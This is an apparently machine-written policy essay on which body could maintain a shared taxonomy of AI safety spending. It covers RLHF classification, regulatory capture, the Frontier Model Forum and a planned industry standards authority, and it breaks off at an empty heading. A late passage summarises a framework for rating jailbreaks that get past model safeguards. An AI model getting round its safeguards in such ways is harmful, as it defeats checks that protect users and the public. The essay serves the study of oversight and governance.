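# Who could maintain a shared taxonomy of AI safety work and spending?

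## What would a shared taxonomy contain, and why does it need a body to maintain it?

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. AI companies, governments and charitable funders all spend money, staff time and computing power on it, but each decides for itself what to count. One company may include the cost of protecting its models from theft while another leaves it out, so nobody can add their figures together or use them to tell which company does more.

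A taxonomy of AI safety work and spending would have four parts. The first is a list of categories, such as research into how models work inside. The second is a set of inclusion rules that define what belongs in each category. No set of rules covers every case, so the third part is rulings, or recorded decisions on cases where informed people disagree. The fourth is a reporting form that specifies the unit (dollars, staff or compute), the period, and the total used to calculate an organisation's safety share. The taxonomy is shared when many organisations report using the same categories and rules.

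Parts of a shared taxonomy already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts technical research into four areas: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems after deployment, and societal resilience, which means preparing the wider world for failures and misuse. It includes research that aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. According to a note to its glossary, different authors use non-equivalent definitions. The document is a research agenda, so unlike a shared taxonomy, it does not need a reporting form.

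*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used an earlier and quite different scheme. It sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches, counting work on developing AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". Casper and Mindermann, for example, list the screening of commercial DNA orders under societal resilience, which seems to fall outside a definition about how companies develop AI.

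The mismatch matters because several proposals would attach consequences to the figures. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes some of them. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project proposed in 2026 a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. The think tank IFP proposes that, if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, companies get incentives to move resources from it into spreading AI's uses or into research that makes the automation safer. All of these need someone to define safety research. Funders could use the same information to avoid duplication, since, as *Mapping Technical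 Safety Research at AI Companies* points out, a funder who does not know what the companies are working on may pay for the same work twice.

Outsiders cannot currently get figures for AI companies' safety spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation, divides the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into compute for research and development, other compute, staffing and other costs, but has no category for safety. For Anthropic, it cannot even separate out staff costs. Published research is a poor substitute for spending data. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an outsider's estimate, shows a steady fall in the safety share of what Anthropic publishes, but acknowledges that the true share may not have changed and that the company's product side may just be publishing more.

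### An invented budget

In this invented example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) spends $1 billion a year on research. Four items in its budget could arguably count as safety work, and the table adds them one at a time.

| Item added to the safety total | Cost | Running total | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | $30 million | $30 million | 3% |
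| Defences against misuse | $50 million | $80 million | 8% |
| Security (protecting models from theft and intrusion) | $70 million | $150 million | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | $200 million | $350 million | 35% |

The company does the same research in every row. It could honestly report any of the four percentages, and the highest is nearly twelve times the lowest. If a regulator adopted the one-third target, the company would miss it on the first three counts and meet it on the fourth, so its compliance would depend on how someone classified a single item.

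Safety's share also depends on the total it is measured against. In the reference case of Gan's model of a frontier lab, capability research takes 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Safety's share rises to about 9 percent if the total includes only research compute (5 parts out of 55). OpenAI's pledge used a third total, the compute the company had secured by a given date, so later growth in its compute would shrink safety's share without breaking the pledge. A reporting form has to specify which total to use before anyone compares two companies.

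### The test case: reinforcement learning from human feedback

The largest item in the invented budget is also the hardest to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments. The developer begins with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Such a model writes fluently, but it may answer a question with more questions, or explain how to make a poison as readily as how to make soup. The developer has the model write two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

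1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores then mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means a chance of about 88 percent. In the last step, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The difficulty is that comparisons favouring the refusal of dangerous requests go into the same score, *r*, as comparisons favouring clear explanations or code that runs. One training run therefore makes the model both safer and more useful, and the company's accounts don't list the cost of the safety part separately.

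There is a decent case for counting all RLHF spending as safety spending. Casper and Mindermann's glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and RLHF fits that description closely. The case against is that the company would pay for RLHF anyway, because customers want a model that does what they ask. In their study of companies' incentives, the IAPS researchers considered, among other things, how far each safety approach could make a company's systems more useful. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, takes a middle course by putting RLHF under "immediate product safety", apart from fundamental research such as interpretability.

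Someone writing the rules has at least four options. Counting all of the RLHF spending gives the invented company a safety share of 35 percent, and counting none gives 15 percent. Putting mixed work on a separate line gives "15 percent, plus 20 percent mixed", which is more informative but doesn't help a regulator enforce a minimum share. The rules could also have the company apportion the cost. If 30 percent of its comparisons concerned harmful requests, it would count $60 million of the $200 million and report 21 percent. But the company would be labelling its own comparisons, and some would be hard to classify because a person may prefer an answer for being both honest and useful.

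The best option depends on what the figure is for. A funder looking for neglected research would want to exclude RLHF, since companies have strong reasons to pay for it themselves, but a government asking how much effort goes into making today's products behave as intended would want to include it. Definitions alone will not settle this, because people can interpret them differently. For example, the Singapore inclusion rule excludes research that makes AI "merely" more powerful, and two careful readers could disagree about whether that describes RLHF.

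Mixed work is a problem for policy as well as for bookkeeping. Gan compares rules under which a regulator commits to a constant safety share before knowing how safety research will turn out. In the technologies Gan tests, the regulator loses little by committing early, as long as safety work does not also advance capability. When it does, the regulator's feasible options change. These results come from a model built on assumed risks, but they suggest that a minimum share is hardest to set for the items that are hardest to classify.

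A good test for any organisation that might maintain a shared taxonomy is therefore to ask who would decide whether RLHF counts as safety work, by what procedure, and how fast.

### What the maintaining body would do

A maintaining body is the organisation that writes the taxonomy, rules on disputed cases, revises it and publishes the changes. These four tasks call for rather different abilities.

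Drafting the definitions takes people who understand the research and can also write rules that a company's finance department can apply. The Singapore document gives some idea of the effort. It drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and recent research agendas, and the draft went to a steering committee and the participants in a May 2026 meeting, with several rounds of revision. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and the document was published in July. That is encouraging, but agreement on categories that feed into published comparisons would probably come more slowly, because they would make some companies look bad and a list of research priorities does not.

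Ruling on disputed cases needs a procedure: a way to submit a case, named people who decide it, a time limit, and published reasons that others can follow. The people deciding also need legitimacy (acceptance by those the ruling affects) and protection against capture, in which decisions come to favor the companies concerned. They would have many cases to decide besides RLHF. Casper and Mindermann list AI tools that help defenders find and patch software vulnerabilities as a research priority, yet a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities is also useful to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier developers, acknowledges in a footnote to its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations that the line between desirable and dangerous capabilities is sometimes unclear, and gives this ability as its example. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other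 AI inside their companies. The compute for that oversight could be counted as safety spending or as an ordinary business cost, and a taxonomy written a few years ago would have had little reason to address it.

The body that maintains the taxonomy has to collect reports and stop organisations from counting a person or a project twice. The Future of Life Institute's survey, for example, asks companies to assign each member of technical staff to one primary team. Getting companies to answer is harder. Five of nine companies returned that survey, and of those only Z.ai gave a number for its safety staff ("10+"). The body needs either the power to require reports or something to offer in return. It also needs to keep some information confidential because, as IAPS notes, companies have good reasons to leave some safety research unpublished. A total that omitted this research would understate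 what they do, but publishing it in full might help the people it is meant to stop.

The last task is to check the reports and revise the taxonomy. Hardware can help with only some of the checking. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and quantify compute, that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell training from inference (the running of a finished model). Telling safety research from capability research is harder because the chips do the same kind of work in both, so someone has to check project records to find out what the work was for. External auditors might do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. To check a safety budget, such auditors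 would still need a rule on what belongs in it.

Revising the categories needs just as much care, since any change can make figures harder to compare with earlier years. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus had three areas of research, and the 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth. If companies had been reporting their spending under the original three, some of it would have changed category in 2026 even if no project had changed. The body maintaining the taxonomy would have to number its versions, publish its changes, and either recalculate the old figures or mark the break. It would also have to correct mistakes, as IAPS did when it reissued its study in September 2024 after a coding problem had left out some relevant papers.

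One committee could write a good first edition and disband, but the other three tasks recur. If no one performs them, each company will settle new cases in its own way and the figures will become inconsistent again.

### The candidates

Seven existing or planned bodies could plausibly take this on:

- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced jointly (the text is in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*), with the advancement of AI safety research among its aims.
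- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a self-regulatory organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to launch by early 2027, on the model of the body that oversees American brokerage firms.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the HAIP reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.
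- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint committee in which national delegations write international consensus standards for AI, meaning voluntary technical documents agreed through drafts, comments and votes.
- NIST is the standards agency of the US government, and it houses an AI centre that was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
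- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries.

An independent research group or charity could also do some or all of the work.

As of early December 2026, none of these bodies appears to have been given the job or to have claimed it. The Frontier Model Forum has come nearest in name, because its brief sets out what it calls a preliminary taxonomy. But the brief classifies safety evaluations, by method (benchmarks, adversarial testing, controlled trials) and by objective. It would help a company describe a test, but it has no categories for research effort or money, so it doesn't settle how to classify RLHF.

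SAFA's reported plans do not include maintaining a taxonomy either. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would write rules for pre-release tests, safety incident disclosure and the accreditation of external auditors. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li [李]), adds that SAFA would spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, which is closer to maintaining a taxonomy. If SAFA took those commitments to include promises of money or compute, it would have to define safety spending, but neither account mentions this.

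Classifying safety budgets would be new work for the five public bodies, alongside reporting on risk management, technical standards, testing and supervision. New legislation might add another candidate to maintain the taxonomy. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals in the US Congress, one still a discussion draft, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Those powers concern what a model can do, so a regulator could use them without asking how much the model's developer spends on safety.

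## By what tests should a maintaining body be judged?

A maintaining body could write clear definitions and still fail. The companies might ignore its rulings, or follow them gladly because they had shaped them. Five tests cover most of the ways this could go wrong:

- Legitimacy: do the people a ruling affects have reason to accept it, even when they lose?
- Expertise: can the staff both understand the research and run a classification?
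- Resistance to capture: how easily could the companies, or anyone else, bend the rulings their way?
- Reach: which developers would use the categories?
- Durability: would the body still be doing the work in ten years?

### Legitimacy

Political scientists developed the usual account of legitimacy for governments, which can force people to obey. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) divides legitimacy into input and output. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part, since people have a reason to obey decisions that grew out of their own preferences. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decisions solve the problem and serve the common interest. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is accountable, transparent, efficient and open to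 consultation.

Most maintaining bodies could not force anyone to do anything, so they would need acceptance even more than a government does. A company that disliked a ruling could stop reporting.

The test of input legitimacy for a taxonomy is who votes on questions such as whether RLHF counts as safety work. The voters should include outside researchers, funders and small developers as well as the largest companies. Scharpf worries about decisions that affect people who had no part in them, such as German interest rates that affect unemployment in France. A taxonomy written by developers alone would have the same defect, because regulators and funders would act on the figures. The test of throughput legitimacy is whether the body publishes its rulings with reasons and allows appeals. Output legitimacy can be tested only later, by whether companies with similar budgets report similar safety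 shares and whether anyone uses the figures to make a decision.

These three can conflict. Scharpf points out that government by consensus has excellent input legitimacy but may produce no effective solution when interests diverge. If every developer had to agree on how to classify RLHF, each could veto a ruling that lowered its own share. Majority voting avoids the veto, but Scharpf argues that it requires a sense of common identity between winners and losers, which rival companies and their critics mostly lack. The body's legitimacy would therefore depend largely on its procedures. Schmidt thinks improving one kind of legitimacy can strengthen the others. Publishing the reasons for rulings could plausibly do this, since a losing company can at least see that its competitors face the same rule.

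### Expertise

A maintaining body needs two skills that rarely go together. It must know AI safety research well enough to notice when a project described as alignment mostly makes a model better at writing code. It must also be skilled at classification and survey work, which includes writing rules that different people apply in the same way.

The second skill is easy to underrate. Suppose two people separately apply a draft rule to 100 projects and agree on 80 of them. If each labels 70 percent of the projects as safety work, they would agree on about 58 by chance, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

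κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The rule achieves only about half of the possible improvement over chance, so the drafters should probably rewrite it before any finance department has to use it.

Statistical agencies know how to maintain a taxonomy but have had little reason to hire AI safety researchers. Those researchers are also expensive. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, notes that higher private-sector pay makes it hard for regulators to recruit specialists. Even a well-paid staff would have trouble classifying unpublished work. Nolan McCarty models this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, where knowledge of what different policies would do is mainly inside the firm and the agency can learn only by monitoring what the firm does. A body without its own experts can borrow some, but the obvious source is the companies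 whose budgets it would classify.

### What counts as capture

The modern argument about capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, controls on substitute products, or fixed prices. Part of Stigler's evidence was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 7,000-pound load on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less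 competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

This is decent evidence that regulation followed economic interests, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferring the purpose of a rule from who gains by it. Almost any rule makes somebody better off. An industry may benefit by accident, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit it. They therefore ask anyone who alleges capture for three things:

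1. an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book in The New Rambler, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that even their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline entry, lacks full proof of the third element.

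A banking dispute over a definition shows why the standard is hard to meet. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, recounts how a Californian sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the federal agency that regulated national banks proposed a rule that classified late fees as "interest", which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and Citibank won. This looks like capture, but Kwak notes that one could defend the policy as a way to make credit cheaper, and that the agency might have reached its reading of the law without any help from the banks.

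None of the candidates has a record of rulings on safety spending, so for now they have to be judged by how exposed each would be to capture. The three-part standard also suggests what records a maintaining body should keep. It could state the taxonomy's purpose before it rules on anything, publish how each change affects the figures, and log what companies submitted and whom they met. People would need those records to tell later whether a bad ruling came from capture or an honest mistake.

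### Four ways in

A maintaining body that depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy, particularly if they can leave. Kwak describes the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, as apparently trying to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation. An industry-funded maintaining body would face similar pressure if a large member threatened to quit over how RLHF was classified.

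Staff moving between jobs can have the same effect, even without any payment to the body. Someone who rules on a company's budget may hope to work there later, and someone who has just left the company may still think of its accounting as normal. A waiting period between jobs helps, but it shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

Dependence on company information is harder to avoid. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and AI has all three. Companies can withhold facts or send more than officials can assess. For RLHF, only the company knows how many of its comparisons concerned harmful requests, so an honest official could approve a bad figure because there is no other.

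The last route is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak identifies three mechanisms: regulators lean toward people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. AI safety is a small field, so a committee's outside experts may well have studied or published with the company researchers whose work they classify. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that this route, too, is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have too many causes. Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if companies had deliberately cultivated it. That distinction matters less for a taxonomy, because categories that drift toward the companies' view are just as misleading if nobody planned it.

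### Evidence from AI policy and standard-setting

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with people from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed a list of channels through which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently. The table lists the channels that came up most often. Its last column applies them to a taxonomy, which the interviews did not cover.

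| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What it might look like in a taxonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies supply the first draft, and debate starts from their categories |
| Advocacy | 13 | Company staff lobby committee members before a ruling |
| Academic capture | 10 | Outside experts depend on company grants or compute |
| Information management | 9 | Companies describe only the safety benefits of mixed projects |
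| Cultural capture through status | 7 | The committee defers to famous company scientists |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored coverage presents a high safety share as an achievement |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. They also had trouble with the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since between them they named 14 different goals that regulation should serve. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to shut out competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

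Some of what the interviewees described is close to the work of a maintaining body. One said that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the compute threshold that defines an advanced model, so that the rules would cover fewer models. Others worried about industry dominating the private committees that write standards. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies choose measures of harm that miss most of the harm.

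The counts show what a small group of informed outsiders noticed in early 2024, but not how often any channel changed a policy. The sample was not random, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold outside the United States. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives a much darker account. It counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms and calls for the public to treat the problem as an emergency, but counting mechanisms doesn't show that each one moved a policy against the public interest.

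There is more evidence on standard-setting, though it predates the current AI industry. *The New Global Rulers*, by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, examines the private organisation that writes international accounting rules and the two, ISO and IEC, that together produce 85 percent of international product standards. Their 2011 article in The Regulatory Review, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, reports that they surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews. Countries prevailed when their firms heard about a proposal early and then took a common position; economic size did not decide the outcome. European institutions were better organised to do this in product standards and American ones in finance, and each side tended to prevail in its stronger area.

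Büthe and Mattli compared countries, but it seems fairly safe to extend their result to companies and outside researchers. A few frontier developers with policy staff and an industry association could agree on a position on RLHF within weeks, while academics, charities and small developers might first hear of the draft when it was nearly final. An open comment period would not correct this by itself. It is a better sign if a body announces a disputed case before anyone has drafted the answer and pays for people without a corporate budget to take part.

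### How a taxonomy goes wrong

Capture of a taxonomy would probably happen through a series of reasonable decisions. The maintaining body might first count only the RLHF comparisons that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It could then add comparisons that favour honest answers, since deception is a safety problem, and later those that favour accurate answers, since mistakes can hurt people. Nearly all RLHF would then count, and a company could ask why ordinary work on reliability does not. In the invented budget, counting all RLHF more than doubled the safety share. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for industry influence that makes rules weaker than the public interest requires. The term would apply here if the companies had pushed for these decisions.

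A maintaining body can show such drift by calculating each year's figures under both the old rules and the new ones. Suppose a company reports a share of 15 percent in the first year and, after a revision, 24 percent in the second. If the old rules would have given 16 percent in the second year, one point of the rise came from changes in the company's work and the other eight from changes in the definitions. A revision can be right even when it raises every company's share, but a long run of revisions that all move shares in the same direction needs explaining.

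The definition can also become too narrow. Stigler allowed that an "other group of like-minded people" might use the state as an industry does, and Carpenter and Moss mention unions and activists who value some goods more than the general public does. A committee of researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI might count little besides interpretability, which would put the invented company at 3 percent. The figures would leave out work against fraud, discrimination and everyday product failures. Funders would conclude that companies were neglecting safety, and would then tend to pay for the committee's own research. Keeping companies at a distance does not protect a body against this, and might make it more prone to it.

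The damage from either error depends on its size. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when it is not. A taxonomy that makes companies look somewhat better than they are could still show which ones spend more than others. One that let every company meet a minimum safety share without doing anything new would be worse than having none, because it would give a false answer to a question that would otherwise stay open.

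### Reach and durability

Scharpf observes that private associations govern their members either through voluntary compliance or "in the shadow of the state", by relying on its laws and enforcement. Likewise, a maintaining body can persuade developers to report, or a government can write its categories into law. Whether developers keep reporting after a decision goes against them, and whether developers in both the United States and China take part, are better measures of reach than the number that answer a first request, because answering is easy before the body has made any rulings. Relying on voluntary reporting also makes it harder for the body to stay independent, since every strict ruling gives somebody a reason to leave.

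Durability matters because one year of figures reveals little about a trend. It requires a budget that no single funder can withdraw, a mandate that survives a change of government, and public records good enough for a successor to continue the series. However, a body that lasts could come to adopt the views of the organizations it classifies. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the commission that supervised the railroads, predicting that it would increasingly take the industry's view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter proves only what one interested observer expected. Fixed terms for the people who decide cases would still be a simple precaution.

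### Independence against access

The hardest choice is how much to involve the companies. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need to see and understand what developers are doing. The Mila brief describes the same dilemma. People close to frontier development are often the ones who can anticipate its risks, but relying on them for information invites capture. Borrowing company staff builds expertise but also opens a revolving door. Advisory councils bring in more views but raise the question of who chooses their members.

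A body could let companies submit evidence and comment on drafts while people with no financial stake cast the votes. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the voters would still rely on what the companies chose to show them. A legal power to inspect records would make it easier for the body to be both independent and well informed, because access would no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. The body would then need people who could interpret the records, and many of the best qualified would have learned to do so at the companies.

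## Could the companies maintain it, through the Frontier Model Forum or a new authority?

The companies employ most of the people who could write good inclusion rules, and only they have records of what each project cost. The simplest arrangement would be to let them maintain the taxonomy. They could do it through the Frontier Model Forum, which has a small budget and publishes only advice, or through SAFA, a new authority that is still only planned.

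### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House committee in June 2026, lists the same six members. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, a US tax category that includes trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its money comes from members' fees and its board consists of members' representatives.

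Siviq, a website for non-profit records, reproduces the Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024 as *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*. According to the filing, each voting member appoints one director, and dues brought in $2 million, about half of which the Forum spent. Revenue rose to $3 million the following year, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If members paid equal fees, that would be about $500,000 each in both years, with four founders paying in the first and six members in the second. On that assumption, a company that left over a ruling on RLHF would take a sixth of the budget with it. The Forum asks firms on its *Membership* page to commit to at least three years of financial support, which delays this threat but doesn't remove it.

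The annual report names six directors, one from each company. Most work in policy or public affairs. OpenAI's director, for example, is its head of national security policy, and Anthropic's is its head of global affairs. The board has no seat for a university, a charity or a government. The tax filing counts four of the five voting directors at the time as "independent", but the form's test concerns payments from the Forum, so an employee of a member company can pass it. The fifth was Meserole, whom the Forum pays.

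Meserole joined the Forum in October 2023 and was its only employee until March 2024. Classifying safety budgets would need a much larger operation, and ten specialists at a full cost of $300,000 each would use up the whole $3 million. The members could easily pay more, but the Forum would then depend on them for more money.

The Forum already makes a decision that resembles the test case when it admits members. A company has to provide evidence that it supports AI safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The published criteria set no minimum amount and don't define safety research. The Forum accepts or rejects each applicant as a whole, so it can admit a company without deciding whether its RLHF counts as safety research.

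### What the Forum has classified so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. Several are taxonomies, and they differ in whom the Forum consulted.

The general one is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024. It draws on the public literature and safety experts within the Forum. The brief distinguishes tests of the most a model can do from tests of how well its guardrails work. Developers usually run the first kind after instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and often includes RLHF, but before they add guardrails. A single RLHF run can train a model for both usefulness and safety, so a finance department can't use the order of the tests to separate the two costs.

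A companion taxonomy, published the same day, sorts tests of whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. To produce it, the Forum met regularly with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also came out of discussions among members and the wider biosafety community. So the Forum does consult outsiders, at least where they know things that its members don't. The members already have most of the knowledge about RLHF, so the reason to invite outsiders would be fairness, and the Forum has less practice consulting people for that reason.

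The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed members' existing safety policies. It found growing agreement on three kinds of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber attacks, and AI systems acting autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member's policy covered at least two, but members differed in how they judged the likelihood of these risks and how they responded to them.

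A survey is a sensible way to find common ground among companies that have each written their own policy. It is less suited to spending, where the hard cases are those that companies treat differently, because it would record those differences without resolving them. The report is also limited to catastrophes, with tens of billions of dollars in damage as one indication of scale. A spending taxonomy with that scope would count RLHF that taught a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but not RLHF that stopped it from helping with everyday fraud.

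The Forum has been slow to revise these documents. Both taxonomies from December 2024 still had "preliminary" in their titles nineteen months later, and its list of publications shows no second edition of either. Its newest classification has better plans for upkeep. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from November 2026, presents a way to score jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. An assessor scores each jailbreak on the capability it adds, the range of that capability, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. The framework has a version number, and the public can comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, the kind of agreement Cohen's kappa measures. A spending taxonomy would need these three features,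 but it would also need someone other than the companies to weigh objections. The Forum intends to review the comments in consultation with its members.

None of the listed titles concerns research effort or safety spending. The closest is *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief that deals with an input. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange some private information, covering weaknesses in models, threats to them and capabilities of concern. Budgets would be harder to share because antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance even on sharing security information.

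A spending form could use the three levels of access in a brief on reporting biological test results, which the annual report summarises. The brief sorts information into what everyone may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what should stay private. A company could then publish its total safety share, show its project list to an auditor, and keep details of sensitive research to itself.

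The Forum would also have to classify its own spending. It has directly managed the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, since June 2025, when the non-profit Meridian Institute announced that it was closing. In November 2025 the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. These sums are small compared with a company's research budget, but someone other than the Forum should probably decide how to count them.

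### The plan for SAFA

The idea of a new authority became public on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, and preferred this to a new federal agency, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

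Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a partnership with the government. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, as 李 recounts. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

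The name and most of the details come from people familiar with the plan who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They described a body that would work without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

SAFA's reported tasks include accrediting auditors but not collecting figures on spending or staff. The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself, which CAISI already does in part.

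The people under consideration would give SAFA a good deal of standing, although 李 cautions that the organisers had not yet approached some of them. Possible leaders included former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. According to 金融界, Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026.

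The scientific advisers may matter more for the test case. Candidates included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that set out the modern form of RLHF. Few people could explain better what an RLHF run does for safety, but a competitor of OpenAI might reasonably object to Christiano deciding how OpenAI's spending counts.

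It is unclear how SAFA would fit with the Forum. All three of SAFA's planners are founding members of the Forum, and setting standards is part of both bodies' purpose. According to 李, SAFA would have more power than the Forum to carry out its standards and might take a direct part in testing. In June, Meserole had told Congress that building on existing channels for sharing information would be faster than setting up new institutions, and the same could be true of standards. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create such bodies in response to public worry.

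### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

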